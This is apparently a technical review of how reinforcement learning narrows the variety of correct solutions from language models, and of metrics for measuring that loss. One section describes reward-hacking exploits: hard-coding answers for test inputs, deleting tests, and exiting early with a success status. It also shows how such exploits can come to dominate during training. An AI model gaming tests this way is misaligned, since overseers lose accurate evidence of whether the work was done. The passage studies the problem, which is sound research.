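# Measuring loss of behavioural diversity in language model agents trained by reinforcement learning

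## How reinforcement learning narrows what a language model does

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after the initial training on text, mostly to improve performance in mathematics, programming and agent tasks, where the model issues commands and reads the results over many turns. It raises success rates but usually reduces the variety among successful answers, so a model that once solved a problem in several ways may end up using one of them nearly every time. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse. Measuring it takes some care because the narrowing is partly the purpose of the training and partly a side effect.

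### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. The policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one output drawn from the policy or, for an agent, one whole sequence of actions. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known answer or a suite of software tests, that accepts or rejects the rollout. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an accepted rollout earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. RLVR has become the standard method for this stage of training, according to *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026). If P is the probability that the verifier accepts a rollout on a given prompt, training raises the average of P over all prompts.

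A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good each answer should be. For each prompt, the algorithm samples a group of rollouts and computes an "advantage" for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, with a cap on how far one update can move these probabilities.

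Suppose two of eight rollouts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If six of eight pass, the advantages become +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight pass, or none do, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient from the reward, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. All passing rollouts in a group have the same advantage, whether the answer is routine or rare and ingenious.

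### Two quantities that training logs usually contain

Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout is accepted. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is. For one prompt with independent rollouts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-P)^k .$$

With P = 0.1, pass@8 is 0.57. Evaluators average this over many prompts, so pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, if two problems each have P = 0.3 before training, and training moves one to 0.9 and the other to 0, average pass@1 rises from 0.3 to 0.45 while average pass@8 falls from 0.94 to 0.5. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* describes such a divergence during supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples), and adds that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. On any single prompt, though, pass@k depends only on P, so a policy that solves the problem in one way has the same pass@k as a policy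 that solves it in fifty ways if their P is the same.

Policy entropy is the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution. At each position one computes

$$H_t=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

over the possible next tokens a, where π(a) is the probability of token a. One then averages over positions, rollouts and prompts; *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) has the definition in this form. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 (in natural-log units). One token at 97% with three others at 1% each gives 0.17. The number is cheap, since the probabilities are already there during training. It is also blind to meaning: a policy can hesitate between "so" and "therefore" at every step of a proof and still produce the same proof each time.

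### Dropping wrong answers and losing right ones

Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions and one wrong answer. Before training, the policy gives the correct solutions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and the wrong answer 0.5. Training could change these probabilities to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, or to 1, 0 and 0. Both resulting policies are perfectly accurate and narrower than the original, but only the second has lost a correct solution.

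Training is meant to remove wrong answers, but the reward neither encourages nor penalises the loss of alternative correct ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that every policy that puts all its probability on accepted outputs maximises the RLVR objective, whether it spreads that probability evenly over all of them or places it on one. Which of these policies training favours must therefore depend on how it moves through the space of policies.

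Reinforcement learning can make correct answers less diverse while making wrong answers more diverse. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analysed training with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Correct answers that were already likely had a better chance of being reinforced, and gained more probability when they were. The most likely wrong answers lost the most probability, which left the remaining errors more evenly spread than before. A single diversity measure over all outputs combines these effects, so detecting a loss of solutions requires looking at the accepted rollouts alone.

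### A ceiling on entropy

Some fall in entropy does follow from success itself. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that makes this exact. Fix a prompt and count the outputs that the policy can realistically produce: K of them earn the reward and M do not, with N = K + M. If the expected reward is C, the entropy of the policy over whole outputs is at most

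$$H_{\text{ub}}(C)=H_b(C)+C\log K+(1-C)\log M,$$

where $H_b(C)=-C\log C-(1-C)\log(1-C)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability C. The formula has a simple reading. $H_b(C)$ is the uncertainty about whether the output is right or wrong. With probability C it is right, and uncertainty among K right outputs cannot exceed log K. With probability 1 − C it is wrong, and uncertainty among M wrong outputs cannot exceed log M.

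The slope of the ceiling is $\log\frac{(1-C)K}{CM}$, which is negative as soon as C exceeds K/N, the accuracy of blind guessing. Beyond that point, every gain in expected reward lowers the ceiling. When the reward goes from $c_1$ to $c_2$ the drop is

$$(c_2-c_1)\log\frac{N-K}{K}+H_b(c_1)-H_b(c_2),$$

and it is larger when K is small. (The main text of the paper has N/K inside the logarithm; the proof in its appendix has the correct form.) Take N = 1,000 possible outputs and let accuracy rise from 50% to 90%. With 100 correct outputs the ceiling falls by 1.25, from 6.40 to 5.15. With only 10 correct outputs it falls by 2.21, from 5.29 to 3.09.

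Jiang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why diversity collapses, but it accounts only for the entropy lost as wrong answers disappear. It doesn't explain why any correct answer would disappear. The ceiling constrains only policies near it. A policy that starts out repeating one wrong answer has almost no entropy to lose, and can become both more accurate and more varied. A policy exactly at the ceiling is uniform over the correct outputs at every level of accuracy. As C approaches 1, the ceiling approaches log K, the entropy of a policy that uses all K correct outputs equally. An observed fall in policy entropy could therefore come entirely from the harmless loss of wrong answers.

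### Why an early lead grows

The gradient used in reinforcement learning narrows what a language model does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives this effect for outcomes in general, and *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) extends the derivation to solutions that a verifier can tell apart.

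Fix one prompt and sort its possible outputs into a finite list. The accepted outputs fall into modes, a mode being a class of accepted rollouts that count as the same solution under some stated rule. The rest are wrong answers. Give each entry a on the list a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, and let the softmax function turn the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}} .$$

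The total accuracy P is the sum of $p_a$ over the accepted modes. A small increase in $z_1$ raises $p_1$ at the rate $p_1(1-p_1)$ and lowers every other $p_b$ at the rate $p_1p_b$. If mode 1 is accepted, adding up these changes over all accepted modes gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_1}=p_1(1-p_1)-p_1(P-p_1)=p_1(1-P).$$

Training in very small steps along the gradient therefore moves $z_1$ at the rate $p_1(1-P)$ and $z_2$ at the rate $p_2(1-P)$. Since $\log(p_1/p_2)=z_1-z_2$, subtraction gives

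$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)(1-P).$$

Both modes earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage over the average rollout, 1 − P. The policy reinforces the mode with the higher probability more often because it samples that mode more often. The ratio therefore grows whenever $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$ and accuracy is below 100%. For two wrong answers i and j, the same calculation gives $-(p_i-p_j)P$, so the ratio of the more likely answer to the less likely one shrinks, which agrees with the flattening that Gai and colleagues describe.

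If $p_1$ = 0.3 and $p_2$ = 0.2, with no other correct modes, then P = 0.5 and the log ratio grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of training time. After one unit, the ratio has risen only from 1.5 to roughly 1.58. Over a longer period, the result depends on how the wrong half of the probability is distributed. The table gives the leading mode's share of all correct answers when the equations are solved over this longer period.

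| Accuracy P | Share of leading mode, if there is one wrong answer | Share of leading mode, if there are very many equally likely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% | 88% |
| 99% | 83% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 99.9% |

If a model's errors are concentrated in one common wrong answer, training penalises that answer directly and its probability falls quickly. Accuracy can then improve without much change in the relative probabilities of the correct modes. If the errors are spread over thousands of wrong answers, each is too rare to be suppressed this way. Accuracy then has to come from raising the logits of the correct modes, and the logit of the most probable correct mode rises fastest.

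In the limit, the leading mode ends up with all the probability, a result d'Aliberti and colleagues state for any start in which one correct mode is strictly ahead of the rest. Reaching the limit may take a long time, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the factor 1 − P shrinks as accuracy improves. Late in training, the ratio therefore grows only as a power of training time, not exponentially as Sinha and colleagues write. The equation covers only the expected-reward part of the update. Adding an entropy bonus or penalty to the objective adds a term to the equation, although Sinha and colleagues claim that the equation holds whatever bonus or penalty is added.

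GRPO moves the model along the same path at a different speed. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the average update points exactly along the gradient of P for Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and for MaxRL, which divides by the average reward instead. The argument extends to GRPO without its cap, because a rollout's advantage still depends only on whether it passed and how many others in its group passed.

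The derivation treats logits as independent, but in a real network the modes share parameters, the steps are finite, and the optimizer does more than follow the raw gradient. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the predictions of a related theory, which uses the same kind of idealised update, correlated only weakly with the changes in entropy in actual training runs. The derivation is good evidence for the direction of the drift but poor evidence for its speed. Experimental results also support the direction. d'Aliberti and colleagues found less diversity among correct answers after training in 14 of 15 comparisons on a model with three billion parameters.

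### What a finite sample adds

The equation describes average updates, which would keep two modes with exactly equal probability equal forever. Actual training samples only a handful of rollouts, so one mode appears more often than the other by chance.

Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy setting where they could read every probability directly. They used GRPO to train a softmax policy over 20 outputs, three of them correct, for 300 steps. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When all three started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, but it was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. Accuracy stayed high throughout. Equal starting probabilities therefore don't prevent one correct output from dominating, and two training runs that differ only in their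 random seed can end up with different solutions.

Sampling also disadvantages rare modes. A mode with probability p is missing from a group of G rollouts with probability $(1-p)^G$. In groups of eight, a mode at 20% is missing 17% of the time and a mode at 2% is missing 85% of the time. A missing mode gets no reinforcement. In the softmax model, its logit does not change, because the advantages in a group sum to zero, while the logits of the accepted modes that were sampled rise, so its share of the correct answers falls. D'Aliberti and colleagues prove that the expected size of the update to a mode's logit approaches zero as the mode's probability does, so training hardly raises or lowers the logit of a mode that has become rare.

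Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible at this point. That is too strong for a language model, which uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes behaviour on others and can revive a mode that never appeared in the sample. Shared parameters also matter for the rest of the account. In their mathematics experiments, Lochab and colleagues made only two passes over the problems, with eight rollouts per problem each time, and a feedback loop cannot get far on one problem in two visits. If the mechanism is at work in such runs, it presumably acts on habits that many problems have in common, such as a preference for algebra over geometry.

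Modestly increasing the number of rollouts does little to prevent this narrowing. D'Aliberti and colleagues raised the group size from 16 to 24 and found diversity among correct answers almost unchanged. This is expected, since the equation produces concentration even without sampling error.

### Why the loss matters

A policy with a single solution may be enough for a user who wants one correct answer to a well-posed question, but it can cause problems in other settings. Many systems draw repeated samples and select among them, which helps little when the samples are copies. Some requests are ambiguous, and the user would like a choice of acceptable answers. A narrow policy is also more vulnerable to change. If a policy spreads its successes evenly over four modes and one stops working, it keeps three quarters of them, whereas a policy that relied on the broken mode keeps none. The mode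 that survives may also be one that nobody wanted. Lost diversity affects training too. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how learning stagnates when rollouts resemble one another, because their advantages discriminate poorly between good and bad responses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about groups that contain a narrow set of strategies, even when some of the responses are correct.

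That last possibility arises because verifiers are imperfect. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) defines reward hacking as a policy earning high reward without completing the intended task. For example, if a task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests try it on four lists, a program can pass every test by recognising those lists and returning four stored numbers, without computing a median. A particular method of reward hacking is called an exploit. The known exploits Gui lists include special-casing test inputs, as in this example, altering or deleting the tests, and exiting early with a status that signals success.

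The derivation above holds whether or not an accepted mode does the intended job. Suppose the mode that starts at 0.3 is the exploit, the mode that starts at 0.2 is the honest solution, and a single wrong answer makes up the rest. P is now the acceptance rate, and it rises throughout. The honest solution's share of all rollouts rises at first, from 20% to about 28% when acceptance reaches 85%, then falls to 17% at 99% acceptance and 7% at 99.9%. Someone who checked the honest success rate early in the run would have seen an improvement.

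*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment that followed a similar course. Exploits made up 30% of accepted rollouts at the start. Acceptance and the exploits' share rose together, and true correctness began to fall only later. (The paper uses "reward hacking" only for that later stage, when acceptance rises and correctness falls. Gui's definition has no such condition.) Because the exploits began in the minority, they evidently didn't need to start out more common than all honest solutions combined in order to spread. The paper also shows that a record of the verifier's verdicts during training can fit several different histories of true correctness. In the worked example, swapping the starting probabilities, to 0.3 for the honest solution and 0.2 for the exploit, makes the same equations drive out the exploit, with exactly the same rise in acceptance and loss of diversity.

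## Deciding when two behaviours count as different

The equations above assume that the accepted rollouts are already sorted into modes. The first choice in measuring diversity is the rule for sorting them, and it can determine the result. Suppose one policy always solves quadratic equations by factoring but writes its solutions in three styles, while another alternates between factoring and the quadratic formula in a single style. The first policy has three modes if the rule sorts by wording but only one if it sorts by method, while the second has two modes under either rule.

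The same problem arises with real models. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled programs for 108 open-ended tasks that specified a function's inputs but not what it should compute. Preference-tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, wrote programs with less varied wording and syntax. Their programs were no less semantically diverse, on a measure that treats two programs as the same if their outputs match on every test input. But that measure also rises when more programs run, and among the programs that ran, the tuned models' programs were less semantically diverse too. The measured difference in diversity therefore depended on whether programs were compared by their text or their outputs, and on how broken programs were treated.

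### Rules that compare text

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested five common metrics on solutions to mathematics problems. The simplest counts shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or symbols. If $G_n(A)$ is the collection of n-grams in solution A, the distance between two solutions is

$$d_n(A,B)=1-\frac{|G_n(A)\cap G_n(B)|}{|G_n(A)\cup G_n(B)|}.$$

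Self-BLEU scores each solution in a set by its n-gram overlap with all the others, using a formula from machine translation, and averages the scores. Diversity is one minus that average. Both metrics take very little computation and reliably detect verbatim repetition, but they also count any rewording as a difference. For example, "y = mx + b" and "mx − y + b = 0" describe the same line. Split at the spaces, the two equations contain nine distinct pairs of neighbouring symbols and share only one, so their distance for n = 2 is 0.89 out of a maximum of 1.

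Embedding distance is meant to compare solutions by meaning rather than wording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings in similar directions, and the cosine distance between two solutions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This takes one pass of a fairly small model per solution. However, two solutions to the same problem have the same subject matter whatever method they use, so the method can have only a small effect on the vector.

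*DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) compared a code-embedding model with the combined judgement of six large language models on 100 pairs of C++ solutions written by people. The embedding had an AUC of 0.709, which means that it ranked a pair the language models classed as different above a pair they classed as similar about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning the embedding on pairs labelled by language models raised the AUC from 0.686 to 0.727. Errors at that rate may average out over a thousand problems if they affect all policies equally, but they make the metric too unreliable for labelling individual solutions.

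Two further metrics are specific to mathematics. Distinct-Equations extracts every equation from a set of solutions and divides the number of different equations by the total. Two solutions with five equations each, three of them shared, score 7/10. The metric ignores prose, but it counts a rearranged equation as a new one, and a geometric or counting argument written without equations contributes nothing. Reasoning path divergence (RPD) uses a language model to break each solution into steps, embeds the steps, and averages the distance from each step of one solution to the nearest step of the other. As Lee and colleagues define it, the distance from A to B is zero whenever every step of A also occurs in B, even if B contains other steps. RPD needs a language-model call for every solution, and on individual pairs of solutions it did no better than counting shared two-word sequences.

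### Rules that compare the structure of code

A parser can turn a program into an abstract syntax tree, which records how its loops, conditions and function calls fit together. Researchers can then remove superficial differences before comparing trees. Shypula and colleagues, for instance, replaced all variable and function names with standard ones. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) applied the idea to SQL, the language of database queries. Their rule records features such as joins, subqueries, aggregation and sorting with a limit, and ignores the temporary names given to tables. A query that joins two tables therefore counts as a different strategy from one that filters through a nested subquery. The rule is deterministic and takes almost no compute, so they could apply it to 128 samples for each of 2,568 questions, or about 330,000 queries per model.

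Structure is still only a proxy for method, since rewriting a for-loop as a while-loop changes the tree but not the algorithm. Jangra and Muresan also tried the program dependency graph, which records which statements control others or pass data to them, but its AUC was 0.657, lower than the embedding's. More precise options exist, but they apply to fewer tasks. In their review of earlier work, Jangra and Muresan describe one project that recognised algorithms using syntax patterns written by hand for each task, so it covered only 11 tasks. Another compared the intermediate states of running programs, which works only for problems where those states are comparable. Solutions to mathematics problems, written in prose and notation, usually can't be parsed into such a tree, a limit that Moussa and colleagues acknowledge.

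Even someone who can recognise algorithms perfectly has to choose how much detail to compare. Jangra and Muresan collected 7,623 pairs of human solutions that language models had judged algorithmically different. They then had a language model label each solution's broad paradigm, technique and data structures. They found that 43% of the pairs differ in paradigm. Counting differences in technique as well raises the figure to 69%, and adding data structures raises it to 91%. The remaining 9% have the same labels at all three levels, despite having been judged different.

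### What people count as a different approach

For mathematics, Lee and colleagues began with a definition. Two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry;
- the structural definitions, meaning how the solution sets up the problem, for example by introducing an auxiliary function or by substituting directly;
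- the representational viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates.

Differences in wording, notation, formatting or layout are surface-level diversity and don't count.

To test whether people could apply this definition, they took 20 competition problems from the MATH dataset and chose four pairs of correct model-written solutions for each. Seventeen annotators, all with at least a bachelor's degree in an engineering-related field, labelled the pairs "same approach" or "different approach". Each of the 80 pairs received two independent labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs, and the authors settled the rest.

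Agreement depended heavily on the subject, at 91% for intermediate algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability. The authors balanced the set so that half the pairs were the same by their own labels. If annotators used both labels equally often, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 67% is only about a third of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Even the 80% may overstate agreement on random pairs from a training run. The authors kept a problem only if they could find two clear pairs of each kind among one model's solutions, and random pairs may be harder to judge.

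Compared with these labels, both n-gram distance and embedding distance overstated some differences and understated others. In one example, solutions A and B both used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while B and C used different methods in similar notation. The metrics rated A and B as further apart than B and C. Lee and colleagues traced such errors to two confounds.

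One difficulty is shared scaffolding, which is the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, including the restated problem, the common setup and the formatted answer. It was measured by how often a solution's words recur in other correct solutions to the same problem, and the median was 61.2%. On problems above the median, both metrics were much worse at separating different approaches from identical ones.

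The other is paraphrase. They had solutions rewritten at two levels while keeping the approach fixed. The lighter level changed only local wording and notation, and the heavier level also changed the overall presentation. Even the lighter rewriting pushed same-approach pairs further apart than different-approach pairs. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because only the same-approach pairs were paraphrases while the different-approach pairs kept their original text, but it shows that a change of wording can move these metrics as much as a change of method. A policy whose style shifts during training could therefore appear to gain or lose approaches even if its set of approaches stays the same.

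### Clustering with a language model

A language model can apply a written definition to thousands of solutions. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a problem with a batch of correct solutions and asked it to group them by approach, naming each group and stating its core idea. In early trials, the model put solutions with the same idea into separate groups because they differed in notation or included an extra checking step. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and instructs the model to merge groups when in doubt and to check every pair of groups at the end.

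The procedure clusters solutions in batches of at most eight, then takes one representative from each group and clusters the representatives in a final pass. This keeps prompts short, but if the model wrongly merges two solutions within a batch, no later step separates them. Clustering up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems cost about $7 per policy, less than a tenth of a cent per solution.

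The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It matched 62 of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed with each other, and therefore only 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, where the authors decided the reference label. Claude Sonnet 5, given the same task, also reached 85% overall, but by the same arithmetic it matched 57 of the clear pairs and 11 of the disputed ones, so more of its errors were on clear pairs. Because the sample is small, sampling error alone gives the 85% figure a 95% interval of roughly 77% to 93%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the pairs come from just 20 problems.

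Lee and colleagues then used the judge to test the metrics that need less computation on many more solutions. For each problem they drew two sets of four correct solutions, one covering n approaches and the other n + 1, and checked whether a metric scored the more varied set higher. They repeated the draw 500 times per problem and defined concordance as the metric's success rate. Random guessing would score 50%. All five metrics did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but their concordance dropped substantially for two approaches against three and for three against four. The pattern was the same with solutions from three different base models, sets of six solutions, other embedding models and harder problems from OlympiadBench.

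Part of that drop comes from the design of the test. Four solutions form six pairs. The number of pairs that mix approaches is zero with one approach, four with two approaches split evenly, five with three approaches, and six with four. Going from one approach to two therefore changes four pairs, while each later step changes only one. This makes the later steps harder to detect with any metric that averages noisy pairwise distances. A metric that recognised approaches without error would still score 100% at every step, so the result does count against using these metrics to detect small changes. But the correct answers in this test come from GPT-5.2's clusters, and the link to human judgement still depends on the 80 labelled pairs.

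*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a judge prompt that counts two solutions as different strategies if they differ in crucial intermediate steps, even if they share a general approach. Lee and colleagues' prompt would usually group such a pair together. Yes-or-no verdicts on pairs can also be inconsistent. A judge may call A and B the same, and B and C the same, but A and C different, which leaves the number of approaches undefined.

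*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) has a model read 32 solutions at once and rate their diversity from 0 to 10 in logic, formulas and overall meaning, then averages the three ratings. The logic rating explicitly includes the order of steps, which Lee and colleagues tell their judge to ignore. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), the judge compares two sets of answers and picks the one with more distinct approaches, or declares a tie if the difference is superficial or unclear. Either method can be enough to rank two policies, but neither labels each solution, so nobody can later check a doubtful case or find out which approach has disappeared.

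Judges also seem to differ mainly in where they draw the boundary. Jangra and Muresan asked their six models to classify each pair of programs as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. The models' rankings of the pairs correlated only modestly, but the AUC between one model and another was high, at about 0.85. They infer that the disagreement comes from the threshold each model uses. A result such as "the policy uses 2.3 approaches per problem" therefore means little without the judge and prompt that produced it. Comparing two policies under the same judge is more reliable.

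### A verifier that identifies the solution

On some tasks, the program that checks an answer (the verifier) can also identify which solution it is. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench around such tasks. For each rollout, the verifier returns either a failure or the identity of a mode, and two accepted rollouts belong to the same mode exactly when the verifier gives them the same identity. ModeBench has five kinds of task, each with 384 training problems and 128 test problems at every level of difficulty. The last column gives the number of known modes for the easiest test problems, though there may be others.

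| Task | Two answers are the same mode if | Known modes: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring: complete a colouring so that no edge joins two points of the same colour | every point has the same colour in both | 6.3 (4–12) |
| Countdown: combine given numbers into an expression with a given value | the expression trees match, ignoring the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 (2–8) |
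| Python: write a one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | the functions return the same four factors | 229 (16–1,512) |
| Algebra: choose operations from a menu to isolate x | the equation passes through the same sequence of forms | 5 |
| Constrained planning: choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | they use the same ingredients, whatever the quantities | 18.2 (8–40) |

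One of the algebra problems amounts to solving x/2 − 9 = −1. A model can add 9 to both sides, giving x/2 = 8, and then double them, or it can double first, giving x − 18 = −2, and then add 18. Both routes end at x = 16, but the verifier records them as two modes. It carries out the chosen operations exactly, so the result doesn't depend on wording, is the same every time, and doesn't require a second model.

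ModeBench achieves this precision by restricting its tasks. Its prompts ask for an executable answer with no explanation, so the benchmark provides no information about the reasoning behind the answer. The meaning of "different" also varies between tasks. Modes are different routes to a result in Countdown and algebra, but different results in graph colouring and planning. A single procedure for colouring graphs could produce all the colourings that count as different. The Countdown rule counts (3 + 6) + 9 and 3 + (6 + 9) as different, though few people would call them two solutions.

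The Python task is the most sensitive to the choice of rule. One of its problems uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93, which have four, two, two and two permissible factors, so there are 32 modes. A function that returns the smallest permissible factor of each number produces 2, 2, 7 and 3. A function that divides each number by that factor produces 9, 41, 13 and 31, and counts as a different mode. If the rule treated a factor and its partner as the same (2 and 9 for 18, say), there would be only two modes.

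D'Aliberti and colleagues applied that coarser rule to their own results. On Python problems at the second difficulty level, their mode-preserving method had produced 0.431 more distinct solutions per eight samples than ordinary training. Under the coarser rule, this gain fell to 0.075, and the gain at the third level fell from 0.419 to zero. With differently worded prompts, the method still showed gains of 0.556 and 0.500, so its benefit on this task depends on the prompt as well as the rule.

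The design also works only where a program can decide whether two solutions are equivalent. A checker for ordinary mathematics problems compares only final answers, so every correct derivation counts as the same mode. Comparing program outputs, as Shypula and colleagues do, has the same limitation on conventional programming tasks where each input has one right output, because all correct programs produce the same outputs even if they work differently. The approach does extend to problems with many valid outputs. D'Aliberti and colleagues also applied it to 21 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, identifying each solution by its outputs on a fixed set of hidden inputs.

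### Validating a rule before training starts

When running a program can't settle whether two behaviours count as different, the studies above suggest first selecting problems with several approaches, since a policy can't lose approaches on a problem that has only one. Lee and colleagues kept problems for which GPT-5.2 could propose at least three distinct approaches that a smaller model could carry out successfully. Only 9 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K (school-level word problems) passed, compared with about a third of the MATH training problems and nearly half of OlympiadBench.

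Next, label pairs of solutions by hand, with two people working independently from a written definition and examples. The pairs should cover each subject area, given the gap between algebra and geometry in Lee and colleagues' study, and should come from the policy both before and after training. A pilot run or an earlier checkpoint can supply the trained examples. The reason for including both is that errors in the rule can change along with the policy. Let q be the true chance that two correct solutions use different approaches. If the rule recognises a fraction s of the truly different pairs and wrongly splits a fraction f of the pairs that are the same, the measured chance is

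$$m = sq+f(1-q)=f+(s-f)\,q .$$

If s and f stay constant and s is larger than f, errors shrink a real change without reversing it. But suppose s stays at 0.9 while training makes the wording more varied, which raises f from 0.05 to 0.20. If q falls from 0.30 to 0.20, m rises from 0.305 to 0.34, so the measurement shows a gain in diversity when the policy has lost some.

A paraphrase test estimates f directly. A model rewords a few hundred solutions without changing their approach, and a person checks a sample by hand. The estimate is the fraction of solutions that the rule places in a different mode from their paraphrases. For a continuous metric, the test compares the distance between solutions that share an approach with the distance between solutions that don't, with rewording applied to both kinds of pair so that wording differs in each. A rule that puts every solution in one mode would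 pass this test, so a second test replaces some solutions with ones known to use a different approach and checks that the rule separates them from the originals.

The next step is to repeat the clustering with a judge from another developer. Lee and colleagues did this and found fewer approaches after reinforcement learning than before, for every training method and with both judges. But the two judges gave different rankings for plain GRPO and a method that rewards varied equations. With GPT-5.2 as judge, 16 correct solutions contained 1.88 approaches on average for the varied-equation method and 1.79 for GRPO. With Claude Sonnet 5, the averages were 1.71 and 1.79.

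Finally, researchers should settle the rule before the main training run: the definition, the prompt, the exact version of the judge, the batch size and the set of problems. Someone who chooses among several rules after seeing the results can often find one that shows a loss and another that shows none. Lee and colleagues developed their prompt on one set of labelled pairs and kept the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final test, so the 85% figure does not come from tuning the prompt to those labels.

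The rule used for evaluation should also not be used in training, since a policy rewarded by a judge can learn to satisfy that judge without using more approaches. Moussa and colleagues used a language model's labels to guide their search for varied solutions, but measured the outcome with the syntax-tree rule. It also helps to specify one coarser and one finer rule in advance. If the change has the same direction under all three rules, the conclusion doesn't depend on where the boundary lies.

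## Turning labelled samples into a diversity figure

Once a rule has sorted a prompt's accepted rollouts into modes, the data for that prompt are the number of rollouts in each mode. Suppose 100 accepted rollouts from the starting model split 40/25/15/10/10 over five modes, and 100 from the trained model split 90/6/2/1/1 over the same five. The trained model is plainly less diverse, but the size of the loss depends on the index used. One standard index doesn't change, while another falls by three quarters. Ecologists faced the same problem long ago in measuring species diversity, and most diversity measures for language models are adapted from theirs.

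### From indices to effective numbers

Let $p_i$ be the share of accepted rollouts that belong to mode $i$. The simplest index is richness, the number of modes that occur at all. It is 5 both before and after training, because a mode with one rollout counts as much as a mode with ninety.

Shannon entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, measures the uncertainty about which mode a random accepted rollout belongs to. It has the same form as policy entropy but is computed over modes instead of next tokens. In the example it falls from 1.46 to 0.43. Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed the sum $\sum_i p_i^2$, the chance that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same species. With modes as the species, this sum rises from 0.265 to 0.814. One minus the sum, the Gini–Simpson index, is the chance that the two differ, and it falls from 0.735 to 0.186.

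Jost, in *Entropy and diversity*, compares using such an index as a diversity to using a sphere's radius as its volume. A community of sixteen equally common species is ordinarily considered twice as diverse as a community of eight, but its Shannon entropy is 4 bits rather than 3, and its Gini–Simpson index is 0.94 rather than 0.88. Jost therefore converts the index to an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would produce the same value. For D equally common species the entropy in nats is ln D, so an entropy of H corresponds to $D=e^H$. Simpson's sum for D equally common species is 1/D, so the corresponding number is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. A treatment that lowers the entropy by about 9%, from 4.5 to 4.1, lowers the effective number of species by a third, from 90 to 60.

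### Hill numbers

In *Diversity and evenness*, Hill (1973) showed that richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index all belong to one continuous family, whose members differ only in how far they include or ignore the rarer species. The member of order q is now called the Hill number of order q:

$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The formula has no value at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 it approaches $e^H$.

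Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, derive the formula from the average share of a rollout's mode. Each accepted rollout is given its mode's share of all accepted rollouts, and the diversity is the reciprocal of the average of these values. The order q sets the kind of average. If the average share is a quarter, there are effectively four modes.

| Order q | Average of the shares | Equivalent to | Before | After |
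|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | harmonic mean | richness | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | geometric mean | exponential of Shannon entropy | 4.30 | 1.54 |
| 2 | arithmetic mean | reciprocal of Simpson's sum | 3.77 | 1.23 |
| ∞ | largest share | reciprocal of the leading mode's share | 2.50 | 1.11 |

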